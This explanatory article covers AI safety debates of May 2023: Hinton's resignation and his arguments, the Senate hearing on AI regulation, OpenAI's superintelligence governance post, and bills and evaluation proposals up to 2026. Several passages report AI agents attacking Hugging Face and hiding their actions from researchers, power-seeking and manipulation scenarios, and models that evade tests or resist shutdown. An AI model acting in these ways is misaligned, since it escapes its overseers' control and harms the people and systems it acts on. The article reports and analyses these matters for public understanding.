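# AI safety in May 2023: Hinton's departure from Google, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement

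## Why did Geoffrey Hinton leave Google in May 2023?

In May 2023 the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity spread from a small circle of specialists to newspaper front pages, the White House and the US Senate. The change was driven by large language models, programs that learn a great deal about the world by learning to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed this "pause letter", Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

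Researchers who were uneasy about the new systems fell roughly into two camps. One feared extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. The wider term, existential risk, also covers other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The other camp pointed to harms already happening, such as biased decisions about people, false information and the growing power of a few companies. Many in this camp thought talk of extinction distracted from these harms.

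Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

Geoffrey Hinton was the best-known member of the first camp. He had worked since 1972 on neural networks, the loosely brain-like programs behind every large language model, including long periods when few colleagues believed in them. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that learned to recognise objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for the next decade. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

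### The resignation

Hinton gave notice in April 2023, and The New York Times first reported his departure on 1 May. Its reporter, Cade Metz, wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that a part of him regretted his life's work. On Twitter the same day, Hinton objected to the implication that he had left in order to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect the company, which had "acted very responsibly". Hinton alleged no misconduct and disclosed no secret system, so his warning depends on an argument about the technology that outsiders can check.

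Hinton also gave his age, 75, as one reason for leaving. Another reason was that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, as he explained on 3 May at EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference.

Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He told the Times that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he worked for Google. He also doubted that a halt was possible. At EmTech, he said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because Google could not stop competing with Microsoft, nor the United States with China, and the benefits in fields like medicine were too large to give up. He also told the Times that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could know whether a company or country was continuing in secret.

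Hinton told the same newspaper that developers should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it, which is close to what the letter asked for. He wanted the result of a pause but did not believe a pause was the way to get it. He signed the one-sentence extinction statement at the end of May, as Fortune (2023) noted, but at EmTech he admitted that he had no simple solution to offer.

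### Why he came to think digital minds might win

For most of his career, Hinton had assumed that computer models were weaker than the brain. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more data, he began to suspect that the models had a better method of learning than the brain. He explained his reasons at EmTech and again on 25 May in a Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the hosts, published the lecture's abstract in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

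The argument depends on where a neural network stores what it has learned. A network is made of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training changes these weights, which hold everything the network has learned.

A program runs the same way on any suitable digital computer. This consistency takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it lets an engineer copy one set of weights onto a thousand machines and get a thousand identical networks. Each copy can process a different part of the data and calculate how its weights should change. The machines average those changes and every copy applies the average, so each one ends up with what all of them learned.

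Brains, on the other path, compute with analog signals at very low power and learn by exploiting the quirks of particular cells. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. One person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head, where the cells and wiring differ. People can pass on knowledge only through behaviour, with the student watching what the teacher produces and adjusting until the student's own output resembles it. At EmTech, Hinton gave the example of quantum mechanics, which one person can teach another only by "a long, painful process".

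A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, one full update is 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. A twenty-word sentence carries around 100 bits, on the classic estimate of about one bit per letter of English, so one exchange of weights moves as much raw data as 160 billion sentences. A lecturer who spoke a sentence every five seconds, without stopping, would need about 25,000 years to say them all. Much of an update is redundant, but even if 99.9% of it were, the lecturer would still need about 25 years.

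Hinton put the point more strongly at EmTech: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This is true of copies in training but was not true of ChatGPT in daily use in 2023, because a conversation with a user did not change the model's weights.

The other half of the argument concerns backpropagation, the learning procedure that Hinton helped to make standard. It works backwards from an error in the network's output, calculating how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. This requires an exact model of the computation, which digital hardware provides but analog hardware, with its quirks, does not. According to the Cambridge abstract, backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog machines, and Hinton came to think that it might also store more knowledge in fewer connections than the brain's method. The human brain has about 100 trillion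 connections, a hundred times as many as the trillion-weight model above. Yet he said at EmTech that models of that kind hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. If both figures were right, the model would store 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain.

That number is much less certain than the one about sentences. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, and "a thousand times as much" referred to breadth of knowledge, which has no unit of measurement. Much of the brain's wiring also handles seeing, moving and keeping a body alive, which a chatbot never has to do. Models seem to get more out of each connection, but people learn far more from each sentence. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, trained on about 300 billion word fragments, while a thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. The argument from sharing is stronger because it follows from how the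 hardware works and doesn't depend on a guess about how well brains learn.

### From smarter to dangerous

A system could learn faster than any person and still do only what people ask of it. Hinton therefore used a separate argument, about subgoals, to explain why such a system could be dangerous.

A subgoal is a goal pursued as a means to another, such as getting to the airport in order to reach another city. AI lacks the built-in human drives for food, shelter and survival, but Hinton said at EmTech that sooner or later someone would give these systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and he thought some versions of ChatGPT already had it. Such a system would quickly work out that gaining more control is a very good subgoal, because control helps with nearly every other goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and writers such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom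 had developed the idea years earlier. Taylor (2023) reported that Hinton, in a BBC interview on 2 May, described chatbots that begin to seek power as a "nightmare scenario".

Hinton argued that a chatbot could act in the physical world, despite having no body, by manipulating people. A model that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would be very good at influencing them, he said, and could get a person to pull a lever it could not pull itself.

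The subgoal argument assumes that a system pursues a goal over many steps, has enough freedom to act, and has not been reliably trained against taking more control than its task requires. The argument about learning does not establish any of these conditions. Averaging weight changes across a thousand copies helps explain how much a system could do, but not what it would try to do or when.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, disputed this argument. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. In June 2023 he told reporters in Paris that fears of an AI takeover were "preposterously ridiculous", and that if a system turned out to be unsafe, people would simply not build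 it. The point about evolution only partly answers Hinton, who imagined a machine that takes control because control is useful, without any urge to dominate. Their real disagreement was over whether builders would notice the danger and stop, as LeCun expected. Hinton, who had just spent a decade inside one of the companies concerned, thought competition would keep them going.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's work on AI ethics, lost their jobs there in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Hinton told CNN in May 2023 that their concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former organiser of staff protests at Google, replied in Fast Company that he had not stood up for them when it would have made a difference. She said the danger lay in the corporations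 that control AI and in harms that already fell on people with little power. Gebru and her co-authors had made a similar criticism of the pause letter in March, arguing that talk of hypothetical digital minds obscured the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few firms.

These objections concern priorities and Hinton's record. They do not weaken the technical argument, and a person can worry about both kinds of harm. But the objection about the race between companies has force. Hinton treated the race as a fact of capitalism that nobody could change, whereas Whittaker saw decisions by particular firms that workers and governments could resist. If she was right, he had given up on a halt too early.

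There was little evidence either way on subgoals in 2023, but there is more now. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's view of the attack. The agents had been told to find out how to exploit a software flaw. They worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they were doing from the researchers. Nobody had told them to hide it, so the case supports the claim that systems that plan will adopt means that people did not choose. It is weaker evidence that such systems will pursue control in general, because everything the agents did served a narrow task.

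Hinton has also refined the argument. In September 2026, he said that a moderately intelligent agent told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would see that the request came from people who wanted a better world to live in. His argument implies that crude misunderstanding becomes less likely as systems improve, which is a real concession to critics who find the old thought experiments silly. The remaining danger is a system that understands its users but whose main goal is to finish the job. It might take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

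### His estimates, and Huang's objection

In May 2023 Hinton spoke mostly about timing. He had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. On 3 May he wrote on Twitter that he now expected them in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". His best-known percentages came later. Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* reports that in 2024, the year he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told BBC radio there was a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (2025) reports that by April 2025 he gave the same range for the chance that AI takes over, and called it a "wild guess". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* records a public conversation in which he gave 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years and described such numbers as "gut feelings". Extinction, takeover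 and catastrophic harm are different events, so these figures do not show a trend. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 he was "probably more worried" than when he left Google.

The BBC programme Newsnight interviewed Hinton on 9 September 2026, in the week that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). Asked about this, Hinton said that 10% seemed "not unreasonable", that nobody knew how to give a sensible figure, and that it would be silly to say 1%. He had at first thought a catastrophe might come within 30 to 50 years, then within 10 to 20, and now within perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the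 interview. His percentage has hardly changed since 2024, but it now covers a shorter period, and a 10% chance over ten years implies about three times the yearly risk of a 10% chance over thirty.

Hinton now has a remedy to propose, which he lacked in 2023. He told the Atlantic in September that the laboratories' calls for a slowdown were better than nothing but not enough, and that government needs independent evaluators to test models. He said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In October he and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack.

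Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticised the percentage itself. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein in a September 2026 interview, which *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) summarises. Huang said that the figure rested on no research, that the doomsayers had a horrible track record, and that such forecasts do damage, for instance by scaring young people away from college. Huang's company sells the chips on which much of the industry trains its models, so he has an interest in the matter. But he has a point about track records. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still employ radiologists.

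*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports an interview that Hinton gave the Guardian on 13 October. Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, which he has put at 10% to 20% over the coming decades. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, but that "it's all happened."

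The bus comparison assumes what Huang disputes, because its passenger has already heard a figure and believes it. The two men agree more than they seem to about where the figure comes from. Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there is no evidence from which to calculate them. But they disagree about what to do with a guess. Huang thinks a number without research behind it should be given no weight, while Hinton thinks that not knowing is itself a reason for care, since with a takeover, as he told the Guardian, "you don't get a second chance".

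## What came of the White House meeting and the Senate hearing?

On 4 May 2023, three days after the news of Hinton's departure, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House did not invite Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. An official said the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products (Mollman 2023, *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*).

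President Biden dropped by to tell the executives that they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. According to the White House readout, the group discussed openness about AI systems, ways of testing whether the systems are safe and work properly, and protection against attackers. The risks in the readout range from jobs and privacy to national security, but do not include extinction. The executives committed only to keep talking to the administration.

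That day the administration also announced $140 million for seven new research institutes, promised rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI, and arranged a public test of the companies' models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Companies did not have to pass the test to keep their models on the market. In August, 2,244 people at the convention tried to make eight models misbehave. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the test, later reported that they succeeded in about 15% of more than 17,000 conversations.

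In July 2023 seven companies, this time including Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included having outsiders test their models before release and protecting the models' weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed by 2024 on what they had made public. The average was just over half of the available points, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights. Some of those eleven may guard their weights without publishing how, but then outsiders can't tell whether they kept the promise.

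### Three answers to Senator Kennedy

On 16 May a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of words written by ChatGPT and spoken in a software clone of his voice, made from his speeches. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

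Three witnesses testified. Altman spoke for OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer, spoke for IBM, a much older company that sells AI to other businesses. The third, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had for years criticised large language models as unreliable.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, got the clearest answers from the witnesses. He asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that Congress might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it, deliberately or not, to kill everyone. He then asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day.

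Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do specific harmful things, such as copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would then audit each model against the standards. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a system, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

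Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. If a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them, and he asked for public money for research into making AI trustworthy.

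Montgomery gave the least specific answer, and Kennedy interrupted several times to ask which rules she meant. IBM argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The law would define the highest-risk uses, and companies would have to assess their systems' effects in those areas and disclose what data the systems were trained on.

The three programmes would apply the law at different points. Altman, for example, suggested the ability to help someone design a new virus as a trigger for licensing. Under his scheme, a test should reveal that ability before release, whatever the model's intended use. Marcus's review would also catch it if the developer planned a wide release, but perhaps not if the model went to a few thousand customers. Montgomery's scheme could forbid using a model to design a virus, but the developer of a general-purpose model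 might have no duty to check whether it could help someone do so.

Senator Mazie Hirono told Montgomery that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so she did not see how a law based on uses could keep the two apart. IBM's approach works better where the use is known in advance, such as lending or hiring. Montgomery pointed out that a company that discriminates in granting credit is responsible under existing law, whether a person or a program made the decision.

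Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the full committee, pressed Montgomery hardest. He asked each witness whether an agency should oversee these tools. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery began to speak of "nuances", and when he asked again, she answered, "I don't think so." She allowed that some tools might need a licence. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

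Her reason was that existing regulators could act on today's harms sooner than a new body, which Congress would need time to build. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Later Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, and she said "absolutely". By the end the dispute was mostly about whether to build the agency first or start with existing regulators.

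Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, was less convinced that creating an agency would be enough. He said Congress could create ten agencies, but if it didn't give them money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around them".

### Altman's worst fear

The senators and witnesses hardly discussed extinction. Blumenthal came close when he read out an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was.

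Altman expected GPT-4 to do away with some jobs and create better ones, and he called it "a tool, not a creature". Marcus gave his own view of employment, then said he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways but did not name one.

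Altman told Hirono that the proposed licences were meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. He thought the government should treat that approach as seriously as other very powerful technologies. But most of the senators' examples were fake songs, false polling places and damage to local newspapers, and none of those obviously calls for a permit to build a model. Near the end Marcus observed that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman, who signed the extinction statement two weeks later, said that it was right to have spent most of the day on current risks, but that the more capable systems might not be very far off.

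None of the witnesses defended a literal pause, although Marcus had signed the pause letter. He told Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted research to continue but opposed releasing AI systems to something like 100 million people without outside review.

Altman thought the letter calling for a six-month pause was framed wrongly. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start within the next six months. He preferred audits and safety standards to a "calendar-clock pause" because nobody had said what should happen when the six months ran out. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Booker said, "Nobody's pausing," and Marcus agreed.

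### Regulatory capture and the right to sue

Senator Peter Welch, who favoured an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman first answered that it could slow American companies down and let China or somebody else get ahead. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which rules or a regulator come to serve the firms being regulated. He worried that Congress would appear to act without really changing anything, and that the paperwork would keep out small companies that could not afford it.

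Hawley worried about a different kind of capture, in which officials are too soft on the incumbents. He thought agencies usually end up controlled by the people they are supposed to watch, and said this had been the country's history for a hundred years. A licensing agency could have this problem and also the one Marcus worried about, rules that are too heavy for newcomers.

Altman responded to the first worry by saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, while start-ups, academic researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use, should face lighter rules. A threshold based on computing power or, preferably, capability would separate the two groups. This would protect small companies while they stayed small, but a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI would still need a licence, under rules that OpenAI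 had helped to shape. Altman also told Booker that having few companies at the frontier had some benefits, because the government would have fewer to watch. That may be true, but the argument also serves OpenAI's interests, since it is one of those companies.

Hawley suggested that instead of setting up an agency, Congress could give anyone harmed by AI a federal right to sue the developer, alone or as part of a group. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people could already do that. Hawley conceded that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, did not protect OpenAI, but said no federal statute guaranteed that victims could take a case to court. Marcus did not want to give up lawsuits but thought they were too slow, since a case can take ten years or more. He also doubted that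 existing law covered harms such as a foreign government producing billions of pieces of false information.

Later events support Altman on the narrow legal point. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California court under ordinary state law. In September 2025 Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill to create the federal right Hawley had described.

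One advantage of liability over licensing is that a judge and jury are harder for an industry to capture than a specialised agency. Another is that officials don't have to guess in advance which abilities will turn out to be dangerous. But a court awards damages after the harm, and the threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. That is a serious limit in a disaster that kills a million people, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The right to sue therefore suits the harms discussed for most of the hearing much better than the one Kennedy asked about.

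### Altman's two hearings

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework that combined both ideas, but Congress never passed it. The framework would have created an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and given people the right to sue. It included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, expressly to reduce the danger of regulatory capture.

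The mood had changed by the time Altman next testified in the Senate, on 8 May 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the hearing was about how to beat China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said he thought that would be "disastrous". His answer does not rule out support for a lighter process, because Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed one. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not mention that he had once asked for licensing.

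Another of Altman's answers that day is harder to reconcile with his position in 2023. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that a senator asked him about a much milder idea, having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for AI. "I don't think we need it," Altman said, though he added that it could be helpful. He later supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In 2023 he had put safety standards, enforced by an agency, near the top of his list.

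In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman changed his position because he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. A more charitable reading is that Altman's support for licensing was already qualified in 2023. He had told Welch that an agency might hand the lead to China, and he had meant licences for systems well beyond GPT-4. But OpenAI's models were much stronger by 2025, so on his own earlier reasoning the case for licensing should have grown.

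Altman has since moved partly back toward his 2023 position. In September 2026, Amodei said the industry must slow down and Altman agreed the same day, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, which goes further than anything Altman asked for in 2023.

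### The bills of 2026

Three years later, several senators from the 2023 hearing were still working on AI safety. Kennedy announced a bill that would make developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, arguing in a letter that attacks by rogue AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Congress left for a six-week recess without holding the vote. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and Trump called an AI takeover a hoax.

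By early December there were three more ambitious proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block a dangerous model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to what Altman told Kennedy he wanted. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would check the models. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, American companies already need something like the prior approval that Altman had called disastrous.

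The FRONTIER Act imposes lighter requirements. The original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, scaled developers' duties to their size, much as Altman had urged, and focused on audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have replaced differing state rules with a national standard. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

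The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, so the draft combines licensing-style controls with Hawley's remedy, as the 2023 framework did. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Most of this would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long at the current pace. The draft has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

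The bills differ in how exposed they are to capture. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private organisations to check the models, and if developers choose and pay their own checkers, those checkers will have a reason to be lenient. SAFE avoids this by using government staff, but it needs the money and expertise that Blumenthal said agencies usually lack.

Companies have also tried to shape the law before any regulator exists. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and wrote that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Hashim's complaint that Anthropic wanted rules that would hardly restrain it differs from Marcus's earlier fear of rules so heavy that only big companies could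 follow them.

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so these will still need Republican support after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The White House has acted on one of Altman's three reforms without a new law. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

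## How did OpenAI propose to govern superintelligence?

On 22 May 2023, six days after the Senate hearing, Altman published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other OpenAI founders. In Washington he had talked mostly about licences for American developers, but the post discussed how to govern systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" worldwide.

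The three men thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They gave no percentage, but the forecast only had to show that people could not wait for a disaster before acting. A little over a third of the ten years has now passed, and the forecast looks cautious, if anything. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Two months later Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

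Altman and his co-authors wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and suggested two ways to do it. Governments could set up one project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. A joint project would end the race but give a single institution control of the technology. The yearly limit would leave the companies as they are, but it would require an agreed scale for measuring capability, which did not exist in 2023.

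OpenAI also proposed an international inspectorate for the largest projects and more research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which it called an open question. The inspectorate depends on this research, because until somebody knows what makes such a system safe, inspectors can only check that companies follow rules that may not work.

OpenAI proposed exempting weaker models from licences and audits. It considered the risks of 2023's systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so everything it then sold fell outside the scheme. It said the public should decide the limits within which AI operates, but admitted that it did not know how to arrange this and promised experiments. Three days later it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for trials of democratic decision-making about AI.

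The post gives two reasons for building superintelligence at all. OpenAI expected it to lead to a much better world, and thought that trying to stop it would be risky and very hard. The cost of building it falls every year and more people are working on it, so a halt would need "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

This second reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post. An agency that could find every large training project worldwide and hold it to a yearly limit would already have most of the surveillance needed for a halt, and it could set the limit at zero. OpenAI could reply that companies allowed some growth have less reason to cheat than companies under a ban. That is plausible, but it only means that a halt would need more of the same kind of enforcement.

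### Which models would the rules cover?

Senator Jon Ossoff had asked Altman at the hearing to define what a law should regulate. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman said the easiest way was a compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation used in training. He preferred a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, which he thought harder to write but more accurate.

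Anyone can estimate training compute on the back of an envelope. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (another word for a weight) and each token, or word fragment, of text. Two of the six run the text through the network, and four work out how to adjust the weights. A model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations.

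President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered the example model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same figure into state laws. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, which the example model would exceed. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. None of these laws requires developers to get a licence.

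A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that, from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. From October 2023 to December 2026 is 38 months, or almost five halvings. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would need about 4 × 10^24 today, which is below even the European threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer about each question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

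Altman told Senator Ossoff that the compute threshold would have to change, and that it would go down as algorithms improved. But each time a regulator lowers the threshold, the rules will cover more of the small companies and researchers whom Altman wanted to exempt.

When Ossoff pressed him, Altman named two capabilities: helping to design a new virus, and persuading or manipulating people. The second is a poor threshold as it stands, because any competent chatbot can change somebody's mind about something. A legislator would have to specify how much persuasion, of whom, and about what. Ossoff also asked whether the law should forbid the ability itself or only its use, and Altman said both.

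### How would anyone measure a dangerous capability?

That same month, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed two kinds of test to address risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm. The paper lists nine abilities to look for, including finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, and copying itself to other computers. Google DeepMind was working on one such test, a game in which a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model would do harm by pursuing goals that nobody gave it, seeking power, or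 resisting being shut down. Shevlane and colleagues expected this kind to be harder to build. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being switched off is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

Under a rule that combines the two tests, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its alignment has failed. They should then release it only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as they intend.

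Under the proposal by Shevlane and colleagues, developers would start testing before they trained a large model. They would check smaller models for warning signs, try to forecast how the large one would turn out, and test it at intervals during training. If the results were bad, they should delay or pause the run, change the method or train a weaker model. In a mature system, an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky run. Developers would release the model in stages, first to a small group of users and then to a larger one, and keep testing it afterwards. Shevlane and colleagues also thought that a company might need to test a model before its own staff used it to write code, an idea that few lawmakers took up until 2026.

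The paper acknowledges that testing has limits. Evaluators can't test for dangers they haven't thought of. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on small models won't reveal them. Others go unnoticed for a long time. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. A company might also train its model to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen built cars that limited their emissions only when they were being tested.

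A test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, so a capability threshold can also miss models it should cover. It also takes effect later than a compute threshold. A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but learns what the model can do only once there is a model to test. It makes sense to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what happens to them.

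Testing a model can itself do damage. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly run test of whether a model can spread to other computers might cause it to spread. A milder case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Would an IAEA for AI work?

OpenAI proposed "something like" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee any project above a capability or compute threshold. The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new authority could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether the systems met safety standards, restrict how widely companies deployed them and set security levels. Companies would first adopt the rules voluntarily, and then individual countries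 would impose them. The authority would deal with existential risk, while each country would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

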